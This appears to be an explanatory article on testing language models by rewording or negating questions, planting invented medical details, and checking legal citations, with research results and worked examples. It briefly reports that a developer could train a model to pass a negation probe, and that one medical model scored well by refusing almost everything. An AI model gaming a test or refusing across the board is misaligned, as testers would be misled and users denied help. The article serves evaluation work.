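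Asking the same questions in three wordings helped to separate two causes of the gaps. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps more often persisted in all three wordings, and averaging would not reduce those.

### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves an error only if the rule connecting the answers is sound, and it does not show which answer is wrong. In Potash's experiment, when a model's two estimates were far apart, the one built from its separate answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. A tool that always used the same kind of estimate in these cases would usually give the less accurate one for one of the two models.

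Agreement between answers is weaker evidence, because a forecaster that always answers 50% will pass the paraphrase and negation checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Still, consistent answers tend to be more accurate. In Potash's data, the models' errors were two to five times as large where their estimates disagreed strongly as where they agreed. But the link is stronger for some checks than others. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of a conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the more contradictory forecasters were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

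For yes-or-no questions asked in two equivalent wordings, the limits are exact. Let d be the share of pairs with different answers. Each such pair contains exactly one error, and each pair that agrees contains either none or two. The average error rate over both wordings therefore satisfies

d/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − d/2

If a legal tool contradicts itself on 10% of pairs, its error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If it never contradicts itself, the range is 0 to 100%.

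An expert can narrow that range by checking only pairs that agree. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 of these pairs at random and finds one wrong. The estimated error rate is then 5% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%. Because the sample is small, up to about 9% of all the agreeing pairs could be wrong, which would put the overall error rate at about 13%.

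## Negating the question

In a negation probe, the tester asks a question and its negation in separate conversations and checks that the two answers are opposed. The aim is to find answers that stay the same when they should change, which is the opposite of the fault that rewording tests look for. For example, the probe can expose a model that answers from the words "warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "bleeding" in a question and ignores the word "not".

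### Building the pair

| Form | Original | Negation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding in a patient taking warfarin? | Is it true that ibuprofen does not raise that risk? | Yes, no |
| True or false | Ibuprofen raises the risk. | Ibuprofen does not raise the risk. | True, false |
| Which is not | Which raises the risk, ibuprofen or a single paracetamol tablet? | Which does not? | Ibuprofen, paracetamol |
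| Probability | How likely is a serious bleed within 30 days? | How likely is it that no serious bleed occurs within 30 days? | Two figures that add up to 1 |

If a model gives the event a probability p and its negation a probability q, the error is |p + q − 1|. Answers of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, give an error of 0.2. The tester can allow a small error for rounding. In the test by Fluri and colleagues, about one in ten pairs of GPT-4's forecasts had a large error of this kind.

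The wording "Is it true that" avoids an ambiguity in English. If someone asks "Does ibuprofen not raise the risk?", the reply "no" could mean either that it doesn't or that it does. "Doesn't ibuprofen raise the risk?" usually means the same as the positive question. A tester who uses such forms should ask for a full sentence in reply.

The second question must also be a true negation of the first. "Does ibuprofen lower the risk?" does not negate "Does ibuprofen raise the risk?", because a drug may do neither. Similarly, the negation of "all NSAIDs raise the risk" is "at least one does not", rather than "none of them do".

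Software can produce many of these pairs. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) wrote grammatical rules for adding or removing "not", "n't" and "never". In a check of 100 sentences, the rules correctly reversed the meaning of 96. They also tried GPT-4 and Llama 2, but both kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning. The researchers suspect that the models tend not to write false sentences.

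Scoring should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that says "yes" to everything gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but no pairs. Scoring by group also lowers results on CondaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. People edited each passage in three ways, by paraphrasing the negated sentence, changing which part of it was negated, and removing the negation. According to figures that Rezaei and Blanco reproduce, one model answered 73% of the questions correctly but was right on all versions of a passage only 42% of the time.

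### From filling in blanks to current models

The method goes back to *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), which added negations to sentences with a missing word, such as "Birds can ___". The language model BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog". On the largest group of facts, about 20,000, the larger version of BERT gave the same first choice with and without the negation 45% of the time. One version of an older model, ELMo, did so 89% of the time.

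Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, so they trained a new BERT on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of new ones, so balancing the text wasn't enough. After further training on labelled examples, it correctly classified every new sentence as true or false. These models also couldn't decline to answer because they had to put some word in the blank.

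Current models can follow instructions and decline to answer, but many still repeat their original answer when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and dropped versions that a model judge found ungrammatical, ambiguous or different in meaning from a plain negation. They then tested eight models on about half of the pairs and counted repeated answers only where the model had answered the original question correctly.

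| Model | Original questions right | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |

Llama and OLMo cannot read images, so they were tested on only the four text benchmarks. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city instead of "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna graded all the answers, including its own. On a sample of Gemma's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human graders on 98% of the decisions about repetition.

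Taken together, the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the probabilities of its tokens. This is surprising, because higher confidence that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to rule Madrid out. The strength of the link varied between models.

Models also tended to favour one answer to negated questions of a given type. They changed their answer less often when the favoured answer was the one they had to avoid. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34% of these cases and 53% of the rest.

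### How the model drops the old answer

Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to the point where it forms the answer. Other units, which they call neurons, raise or lower the scores of particular words. In questions that the model handled correctly, a negation had three effects:

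- Heads that draw on the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" gave that word less attention.
- Other heads strengthened the general idea that the answer should be a city.
- Certain neurons raised the score of a favourite city, such as Paris.

A person could answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" by recalling Madrid and then choosing any other city. In these models, the negation makes "Madrid" less likely and a default answer more likely, and this default hardly depends on which answer is excluded. "What is not the capital of France?" is therefore particularly hard if the default is Paris.

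The same changes occurred when the model repeated its answer, but they were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. The researchers then artificially strengthened the changes in 606 pairs on which Gemma had repeated its answer. The original answer disappeared in 42% of them, and the other three models responded similarly. This is good evidence that weak suppression causes some of the failures.

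It doesn't explain why models repeat confident answers more. Yoon and colleagues did not find that the retrieving heads supported the original answer more strongly in failures for any of the four models. This counts against the natural explanation, which is that the model retrieves confident answers more strongly, so suppression has more to overcome.

They also trained Gemma 3 12B to shift further away from answers it was confident about. Repetition fell from 42% to 3% on the benchmark used for training and from 53% to 15% on the other five, with almost no loss on general tests. A developer could therefore train a model to pass this kind of probe fairly easily, so a tester should include forms of negation that the training is unlikely to have covered.

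### Misunderstanding or a sensible guess

Few people want to know what is not the capital of Spain, so someone who types that question has probably made a slip, and "Madrid" may be the most helpful reply. Yoon and colleagues told the model judge that checked their questions to ignore whether a question was natural or plausible in conversation. They also report no human answers to the same questions, so the share of people who would reply "Madrid" is unknown. The link with confidence is consistent with this objection too, because the more confident a model is that Madrid is the capital, the more likely a slip may seem.

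Results from one benchmark count against the idea that these answers are slips. The models had to complete statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___", where a slip is a less likely explanation. Yet all eight models repeated the original answer more often here than on the ordinary factual questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 49% of cases, compared with 34%. The two sets cover different facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

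Writing out its working before answering could also let a model account for a "not" it had first missed. Yoon and colleagues do not state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did this.

Claude Sonnet 5 can handle negation in other conditions. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave six models logic puzzles made of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", with chains of negations eight deep. The prompt specified how to interpret "not" when the rules were circular. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly and applied the rules correctly in their written working. The best of three older open models scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the interpretation of "not".

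Its 40% repetition rate therefore cannot come from a general inability to process "not". The rate probably reflects a mix of odd questions and quick answers, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. A tester can separate the two causes by adding a natural version of each question, such as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain", and running every version with reasoning on and off. If a model repeats itself on 40 of 100 odd questions but only 5 of 100 natural ones, most of the 40 repeated answers are probably guesses about what the user meant.

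The objection is much weaker in a pharmacy, where "Which of these painkillers should I not take with warfarin?" is an ordinary question. If the choice is between ibuprofen and paracetamol, a model that misses the "not" will name paracetamol, and the patient may then avoid it and take ibuprofen.

### Negated text and hallucination detectors

A model may also misread negation when it checks someone else's answer. For *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took texts from three hallucination-detection datasets and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each, which made true texts false and false texts true. The resulting dataset, NegHalu, contained 1,950 pairs after automatic checks and a manual review. Four small models then judged whether each text contained a hallucination.

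Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 78% to 45% on dialogue and from 77% to 55% on question answering. Half of these texts were hallucinated, so guessing would have scored 50%. On the three tasks from the largest collection, the four models together correctly classified 82% of the false negated texts but only 14% of the true ones. They were largely treating "not" as a sign of hallucination. Asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help.

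Some of the true texts may have been poor answers. If someone asks who wrote a novel, "Dickens did not write it" can be true without answering the question, and a detector might reject it for that reason. All four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that now serve as judges. A hospital can test its own judge with matched true statements, such as "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin" and "ibuprofen does not lower the risk of bleeding with warfarin". The judge should accept both.

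### Negative findings in medicine

Much medical knowledge consists of negative findings, such as the finding that a treatment does not help. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from 289 guidelines written by US professional societies and insurers. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "no evidence". The model answered 56.3% of all questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "no". One of its wrong answers was that adding dry needling, a treatment with fine needles, to standard physical therapy gives people with chronic neck pain an additional benefit. According to the guideline, it "provides no added benefit".

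Wang and Chen attribute this to complex negative wording in the guidelines. But in this test the model received only the question, without the guideline, so it had no guideline sentence to misinterpret. The result is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini tends to answer "yes" when it hasn't learned the finding.

The lean towards "yes" was weaker in a larger model. On about 8,500 questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a treatment, GPT-4o-mini was right on 78% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 40% of those whose answer was "no". GPT-5 scored 76% and 65%. Both did worst when the correct answer was "no evidence", where GPT-4o-mini scored 17% and GPT-5 scored 37%. GPT-4o wrote the answer key, and a manual check found 86 of 100 entries fully consistent with their source, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

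In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models that read chest X-rays. In the main test, they asked which finding was present and offered three options, such as "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid), "no consolidation" and another finding. The first was always correct. In a control test on 210 of the 235 questions, they replaced the last two options with findings the patient did not have.

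| Model | Chose the negated option | Right with the negated option | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 65% | 30% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| MedGemma 27B | 45% | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 62% | 46% |

The first three models clearly favored the "no" option. In a repeat with 135,754 questions, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2.5-VL also chose it more than 62% of the time. But MedGemma 4B still missed 43% of the findings in the control, which left out that option. In some cases, then, it may have answered "no consolidation" because it failed to detect the consolidation, which is a fault of vision rather than language. GPT-4o did worse in the control, so other findings misled it more often than the negated option did.

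With step-by-step reasoning, MedGemma 4B chose the negated option 122 times instead of 153, and Qwen2.5-VL chose it 57 times instead of 153. On questions about which finding was absent, such reasoning seemed to make LLaVA-Med much worse, raising its errors of this kind from 42 to 446 out of 507. However, the benchmark's correct answer there is "pneumothorax", and "no pneumothorax" is counted as a contradiction, although many doctors would take both replies to mean that the patient has no pneumothorax.

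Fang and colleagues also propose a simple correction. If the question asks what is present and the model answers "no consolidation", software changes the answer to "consolidation". This raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy from 31% to 97% on the full set, but the named finding was present in every image, so the change could never be wrong. The software doesn't check the X-ray, so if a patient's lungs were clear, it would change a correct answer into a false diagnosis.

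### "No evidence of", "not contraindicated" and "unless"

Doctors and lawyers use negative phrases that are easy to confuse with stronger ones. "No evidence of pneumonia" in an X-ray report means the radiologist saw no sign of it. "No evidence that the drug helps" may mean that trials found no benefit or that nobody has run a trial. A probe should include both situations and check that the model distinguishes them.

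Negation also causes problems in image search. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, give the example of a radiologist looking for scans with "bilateral consolidation with no evidence of pneumonia". They tested two medical models that match images with text. The models first chose between two conditions, then between "this image shows lung opacity" and "this image does not show lung opacity". Accuracy was 15.8 percentage points lower on the second task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH. A search tool using such a model could return the scans the radiologist wanted to exclude.

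"Contraindicated" means that a patient should not have a treatment, so "not contraindicated" removes that objection without recommending the treatment. A tester can supply the sentence "Drug A is not contraindicated in patients taking warfarin" and ask whether the drug is contraindicated in these patients and whether the sentence recommends it, and the model should answer no to both questions.

"Unless" introduces an exception. The NHS advises patients on warfarin not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, so the correct answer for a patient depends on whether a doctor has. Similarly, an insurance contract might cover water damage unless the house has stood empty for more than 30 days.

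| Facts given to the model | Does the policy cover the damage? | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty for 10 days | Yes | No |
| Empty for 40 days | No | Yes |
| Nothing about how long | Depends on who must prove the exception | Unknown |

The interpretations tested by Bao and colleagues differ on the last row. Under one, anything that nobody can prove counts as false, much as a court treats a defendant as innocent until proven guilty. The exception then does not apply, and the policy pays. Under a stricter interpretation, a conclusion holds only if it is true in every situation consistent with the facts, so the model should not conclude that the policy pays. A legal tester has to state which interpretation applies before marking either answer wrong.

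Few published tests deal with negation in legal text. The closest is probably the insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues, which compared a model's answers across nine forms of the same question. The answer to the plain form, "is John covered?", differed from the model's majority answer in 9% of cases. The figure was 24% for "is John not covered?", 50% for asking whether the model agreed that John was not covered, and 61% for asking whether it disagreed that he was covered.

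The models tested were mostly small, and a bare "yes" or "no" to "is John not covered?" is ambiguous even to people. The study also did not vary the exceptions in the policies. A law firm would have to create that test itself, starting with the "unless" and "except" clauses in its own contracts and writing two versions of the facts for each, one where the exception applies and one where it does not.

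## Changing a detail or planting a false one

Adding "not" to a question reverses the right answer, but changing a fact may reverse the answer, leave it the same or require the model to object. Suppose a model is asked, "A 70-year-old woman takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat and has a sore knee. Would ibuprofen raise her risk of bleeding?" The right answer is yes.

| Test | Change to the case | Sound response |
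|---|---|---|
| Decisive detail | A single paracetamol tablet replaces ibuprofen | The answer changes to no |
| Irrelevant detail | A sore shoulder replaces the sore knee | The answer stays yes |
| Planted falsehood | "Her serum neurostatin is low, which protects her from bleeding" | The answer stays yes, and the model questions the blood test, which is invented |

An expert should decide beforehand which details matter, because some are only partly irrelevant. Lowering the woman's age to 30 might change the size of the risk but not its direction. If stomach pain replaced the sore knee, the answer would still be yes, but the advice should become more urgent because the pain could come from an ulcer.

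As with negation, when a changed detail should change the answer, the model passes only if it answers both versions of the question correctly. If the change is irrelevant, such as a rewording, the test needs word-for-word repeats of the question as a control.

### Changing only who the patient is

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases that doctors had checked. They ran each case once without a social or demographic label and once with each of 32 labels, keeping the clinical facts the same. For each version, they asked GPT-5 how urgent the case was, whether the patient needed further tests, what level of treatment to give and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

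GPT-5 rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental-health assessment in every case, while GPT-4o had done so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. A patient's background can be medically relevant, so not every difference is a fault. But recommending the assessment in all 500 varied emergencies suggests that the model was responding to the label rather than the case.

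An earlier test covered nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, again with 32 backgrounds. The models occasionally changed their decisions even though the clinical details were identical, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account by Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers ran the test.

A tester can also vary several details at once. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used a factorial design, which combines changes systematically, to test 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each. Four details with two versions each, for example, make 16 combinations. This design can reveal details that affect the answer only in combination. A model might give the same answer when only the warfarin patient's job or only her age changes, but a different answer when both change.

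### Answers that rest on the wrong cue

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, changed a question to find out which words had led a model to a wrong answer. In one example, the question asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The answer was Stewart, because Clapton had been associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, probably because it had learned a stronger link between him and the record label.

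In their account, the words of a question activate competing associations, or "keys", and each key k leads to an answer:

P(answer | question) = Σ_k P(k | question) × P(answer | question, k)

If the key for Clapton gets a weight of 0.7 and the key for Stewart gets 0.3, the model will favour Clapton even though it has learned the fact that rules him out. A key's weight depends on how often the association appeared in training and how closely the question's words are tied to it. To test the effect of frequency, the researchers trained three models further on facts about invented people. The more often a fact appeared, the more the models favoured the person it belonged to. The effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama 3.2.

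The detection software first blanks out each keyword in turn and measures how much this shifts the model's preference between its chosen answer and an alternative. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the process with the remaining ones. Removing a misleading keyword often makes the model switch from a wrong answer to the right one. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword that supported it tends to leave the model without a clear preference.

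The second stage is necessary because a model can depend strongly on one word and still be right. On ScientistQA, a set of questions in which the model chooses between two scientists, blanking out a keyword shifted the model's preference about as much when its answer was right as when it was wrong.

A tester without access to the model's internals can try a simpler version. Suppose the question is "A patient stopped taking warfarin last year and takes no other medicine. Would an interaction with warfarin raise her risk of bleeding if she took ibuprofen?" The correct answer is no. If the model answers yes, the tester can replace "warfarin" with "a medicine" and ask again. If the answer changes to no, that would suggest the drug's name had influenced the first answer more than the word "stopped" had.

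The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column is the share of errors that Tong and colleagues attributed to a misleading cue. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP contains questions about a supplied passage.

| Questions | Errors from a misleading cue | Keyword removal | Semantic entropy | Check against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known to the model | 57% | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
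| ScientistQA, all questions | 35% | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA | 11% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 47% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DROP | 57% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The evidence check did best on ScientistQA, where it had full profiles of the scientists. Across all the ScientistQA questions, 43% of the errors came from missing knowledge. Keyword removal, like any other change to the question, can only bring out knowledge the model already has, while a profile supplies the missing facts. Without such profiles, the check was no better than guessing on GSM8K and barely better on DROP.

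The results support the theory only in part. Keyword removal should work best where misleading cues cause most of the errors, yet it scored highest on TriviaQA, where those cues caused only 11% of errors. It also had two advantages over semantic entropy. Its classifier was trained on labelled answers, and ScientistQA offers only two choices, so repeated answers give semantic entropy little variation to measure.

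### Planting an invented detail

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested six models on 300 cases written by doctors, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test (*Communications Medicine*, 2025). HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. One model described the nonexistent Helkand Disease as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea".

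Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases, averaging 66%. A distilled version of DeepSeek, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, did worst, and GPT-4o did best at 53%. Since the best model's rate is above 50%, the lower figure may come from only part of the test.

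Lowering the temperature made no real difference. One would expect this, because a lower temperature makes a model's most likely reply even more likely, whether or not that reply is sound. Suppose a model accepts one invented detail with a probability of 0.7 and another with a probability of 0.3. If acceptance were a single choice between two tokens, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change these probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.16 but leave their average at 0.5.

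A tester can also plant a false premise about real things. An example is "Since vitamin K strengthens warfarin, should she eat less spinach?", when vitamin K actually weakens warfarin. The tester should also ask directly, in a separate conversation, how vitamin K affects warfarin. If the model answers that correctly but accepts the false premise in the first question, it has the information but fails to use it, whereas a model that gets both wrong probably lacks the information. Legal testers can use the same method by asking about a ruling that no court ever made, and medical testers can plant false details in real patient records.

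### Which replies count as failures

Suppose the patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen and mentions her low serum neurostatin. These invented replies show how a model might respond.

| Reply | Treatment of the invented test | Result under Omar's definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Low neurostatin protects against bleeding, so ibuprofen is reasonable." | Elaborates and acts on it | Failure |
| "With low neurostatin and warfarin, you should avoid ibuprofen." | Repeats it as valid | Failure |
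| "You take warfarin, so you should avoid ibuprofen." | Ignores it | Pass |
| "I don't know of a test called serum neurostatin. Please check the name. You should avoid ibuprofen with warfarin." | Challenges it | Pass |

The definition, as Medical Economics describes it, counts the two failures equally, although only the first could directly cause a bleed. It also counts the two passes equally. Ignoring the invented test gives the patient safe advice but leaves a false entry in her record that may mislead the next reader. For a tool that summarises records, failing to flag the invented test should probably count as at least a partial failure.

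Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 named something that does not exist, so any substantive account of it had to be unsupported. They then sorted the errors by consequence into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers, reasoning that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things.

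Testers can measure the harm simply by running each case with and without the planted detail. If the model advises against ibuprofen both times, for example, the false detail did not change the advice, even if the model repeated that detail. If the advice changes from "avoid" to "reasonable", the error is serious.

### False advice in a realistic document

Omar and colleagues published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. It tested models on real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine models and over a million prompts. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted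 this advice.

The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt reports acceptance rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit myths. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

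The gap between notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for that, because the two differed in their false claims as well as their style. Advice to drink cold milk sounds harmless, whereas many popular health myths have been publicly debunked, perhaps in the models' training data. To isolate the effect of style, a tester would have to put the same false claim into both kinds of text.

To test framing, the researchers presented the same claims neutrally and then with ten kinds of faulty argument. Saying that a senior clinician supported the claim raised acceptance slightly, to 34.6% according to Medical Brief. Warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences also raised acceptance, but saying that many people believed the claim lowered it by almost 20 percentage points.

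This drop does not necessarily mean the models became better at recognising false claims. A summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center notes that all the material contained false information, so a model could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Perhaps the phrase "many people believe this" makes a model doubt true claims too. The medical model MediPhi accepted 0% of the false claims, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost everything.

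GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the false claims in this study, compared with 53% of the invented details in the 2025 test. The gap may reflect differences between the tests rather than an improvement in the model. The later study's prompts asked whether a claim was medically correct, which invites doubt, while the earlier study's prompts asked the model to work on a case. The false material also differed. A hospital should therefore test a model with the kind of prompt its staff will use, since a model that spots an error when asked to look for one may still copy it into a summary.

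Models trained specifically for medicine did worse than general ones, though this comparison mixes the effect of medical training with that of size.

### What a warning does to true details

In a second round of the 2025 test, the researchers added one line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate. The warning cut errors by a third on average and by more than half for GPT-4o, though Klang said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that it cut them "nearly in half". In a separate part of their GPT-5 study, Omar and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one.

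| Model | Accepted the invented detail | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |

GPT-5 may have improved so much because it could already detect most of the invented details but flagged them only when the prompt invited it to. Alternatively, the warning may have made it more likely to question anything unfamiliar, including rare but genuine conditions. Tests that use only invented details cannot distinguish between these explanations, and no published study seems to have measured how often such a warning makes models reject true details.

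Even a small increase in wrongly rejected details could cancel the benefit. Let q be the share of cases that contain a false detail, a the fall in the acceptance rate for false details, and b the rise in the rejection rate for true ones. If each case has one detail that the model might doubt, the warning reduces the total number of errors only if

q × a > (1 − q) × b

If 20 of 1,000 cases contain a false detail, the warning prevents about four errors with the six-model average improvement and about 11 with GPT-5's larger one. If the warning also makes the models reject a true detail in 1% of the other 980 cases, it causes about ten new errors, which is more than it prevents on average and roughly the same as it prevents with GPT-5.

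Ignoring a genuine test result is a more harmful error than asking a nurse to confirm it, because asking takes a minute, while ignoring the result could lead to the wrong treatment. The tester should record which of these errors the model makes.

Measuring b requires a real but uncommon counterpart for each invented detail. In the warfarin case, the counterpart to low serum neurostatin could be low protein C, which is real and makes clots more likely. A useful warning would make the model flag the neurostatin as doubtful and still take the protein C into account.

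Broader safety reminders have the same problem. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that short reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, 19 of which improved. But a model can make fewer harmful choices by becoming more cautious about everything, so a hospital should also count how many sound instructions the model stops following.

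### Planted errors and real mistakes

False details reach a model in ordinary use through typing errors, misheard symptoms and old entries copied forward in a patient's record. Most of these mistakes involve things that exist. A note may list warfarin a year after the patient stopped taking it, or give the dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. A patient may say that a doctor approved ibuprofen when the doctor approved paracetamol.

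An invented name matches nothing the model has learned, which gives the model a reason to doubt it. But nobody could detect an outdated mention of warfarin from the sentence it appears in alone. A model that challenges every invented disease may therefore still miss most real mistakes. Accepting an unfamiliar test name is sometimes sensible, however, because hospitals use local abbreviations and laboratories introduce new tests after a model's training ends. Giving the same cases to doctors would show how often a careful human reader objects.

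A hospital can make the test more realistic by putting mistakes its staff have already corrected back into anonymized copies of the records. Some of these cases should contain evidence of the error, such as a later note that the patient had stopped warfarin, because a model can reasonably be expected to notice a contradiction. If the record contains no such evidence, the model can only be expected to state which facts its advice depends on.

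Invented names can leak into training data like any other test question, so testers need new ones for each evaluation. News reports have now printed "Helkand Disease" and "serum neurostatin" and explained that neither is real, so a newer model may reject both while still accepting an invented name it has never seen. If a false account spreads without a correction, a model can instead learn to treat the invented name as real. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher Osmanovic Thunström describes leaving traces of an invented condition for AI systems to pick up, to show how they can turn a loose mention into a seemingly established disease.

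## Testing a model for legal work

Courts publish their decisions under a name, a date and a page number, so a tester can check much of a legal answer against records. But a citation to a real case may still be worthless, because a decision's authority depends on which court made it, whether a later court has overturned it, and exactly what the judges wrote. A model can get any one of these wrong even when it gets the others right.

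### An early test on case law

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts (where most cases begin), the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. It put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Those models are out of date, but the design is still worth copying because it checks answers against records, repeats questions and includes questions with false premises.

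For nine of the 14 tasks, the right answers came from case records. The models had to say whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is, who wrote the majority opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, and when a later court overruled it. They also had to quote from the opinion, name another case it cites, and say whether two cases agree. Across these nine tasks, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

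The other five tasks had no ready answer key. They covered a case's facts, its procedural posture (how it reached the court), its later history, its core legal question and its central holding (the rule the case stands for). The researchers took 100 cases from each level, asked each question twice at a temperature of 1, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other.

The table gives GPT-4's error rates. For all rows but the last, the prompt included three worked examples.

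| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court that decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Name the opinion's author | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name another case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Give the case's citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Say whether the court affirmed or reversed | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| State the central holding (contradictions only) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

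The perfect score in the first row means little, because the prompt included the citation, and "U.S." in a citation identifies a Supreme Court decision. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing when asked whether a court affirmed or reversed. The models did best at confirming that a case exists, but every case in that task was real, and the models tended to say yes to any name.

Dahl and colleagues treat the share of contradictory pairs as a lower bound on the error rate, but as with reworded questions, the share of wrong answers could be only half that. Like other self-consistency tests, the method misses errors that a model makes consistently. GPT-4 contradicted itself on the later history of only 8% of Supreme Court cases, because it tended to say that the litigation ended at the Supreme Court. But the Court sends many cases back to a lower court.

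The researchers counted abstentions as correct, which may have distorted some results. Without worked examples, GPT-4 gave a false quotation for 0.1% of the cases from the courts of appeals and the district courts. With the examples, it did so for 64% and 74% respectively. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 declined to quote until the examples showed it how to answer, although the researchers describe abstentions as generally rare. A legal tester should report abstentions separately from correct answers.

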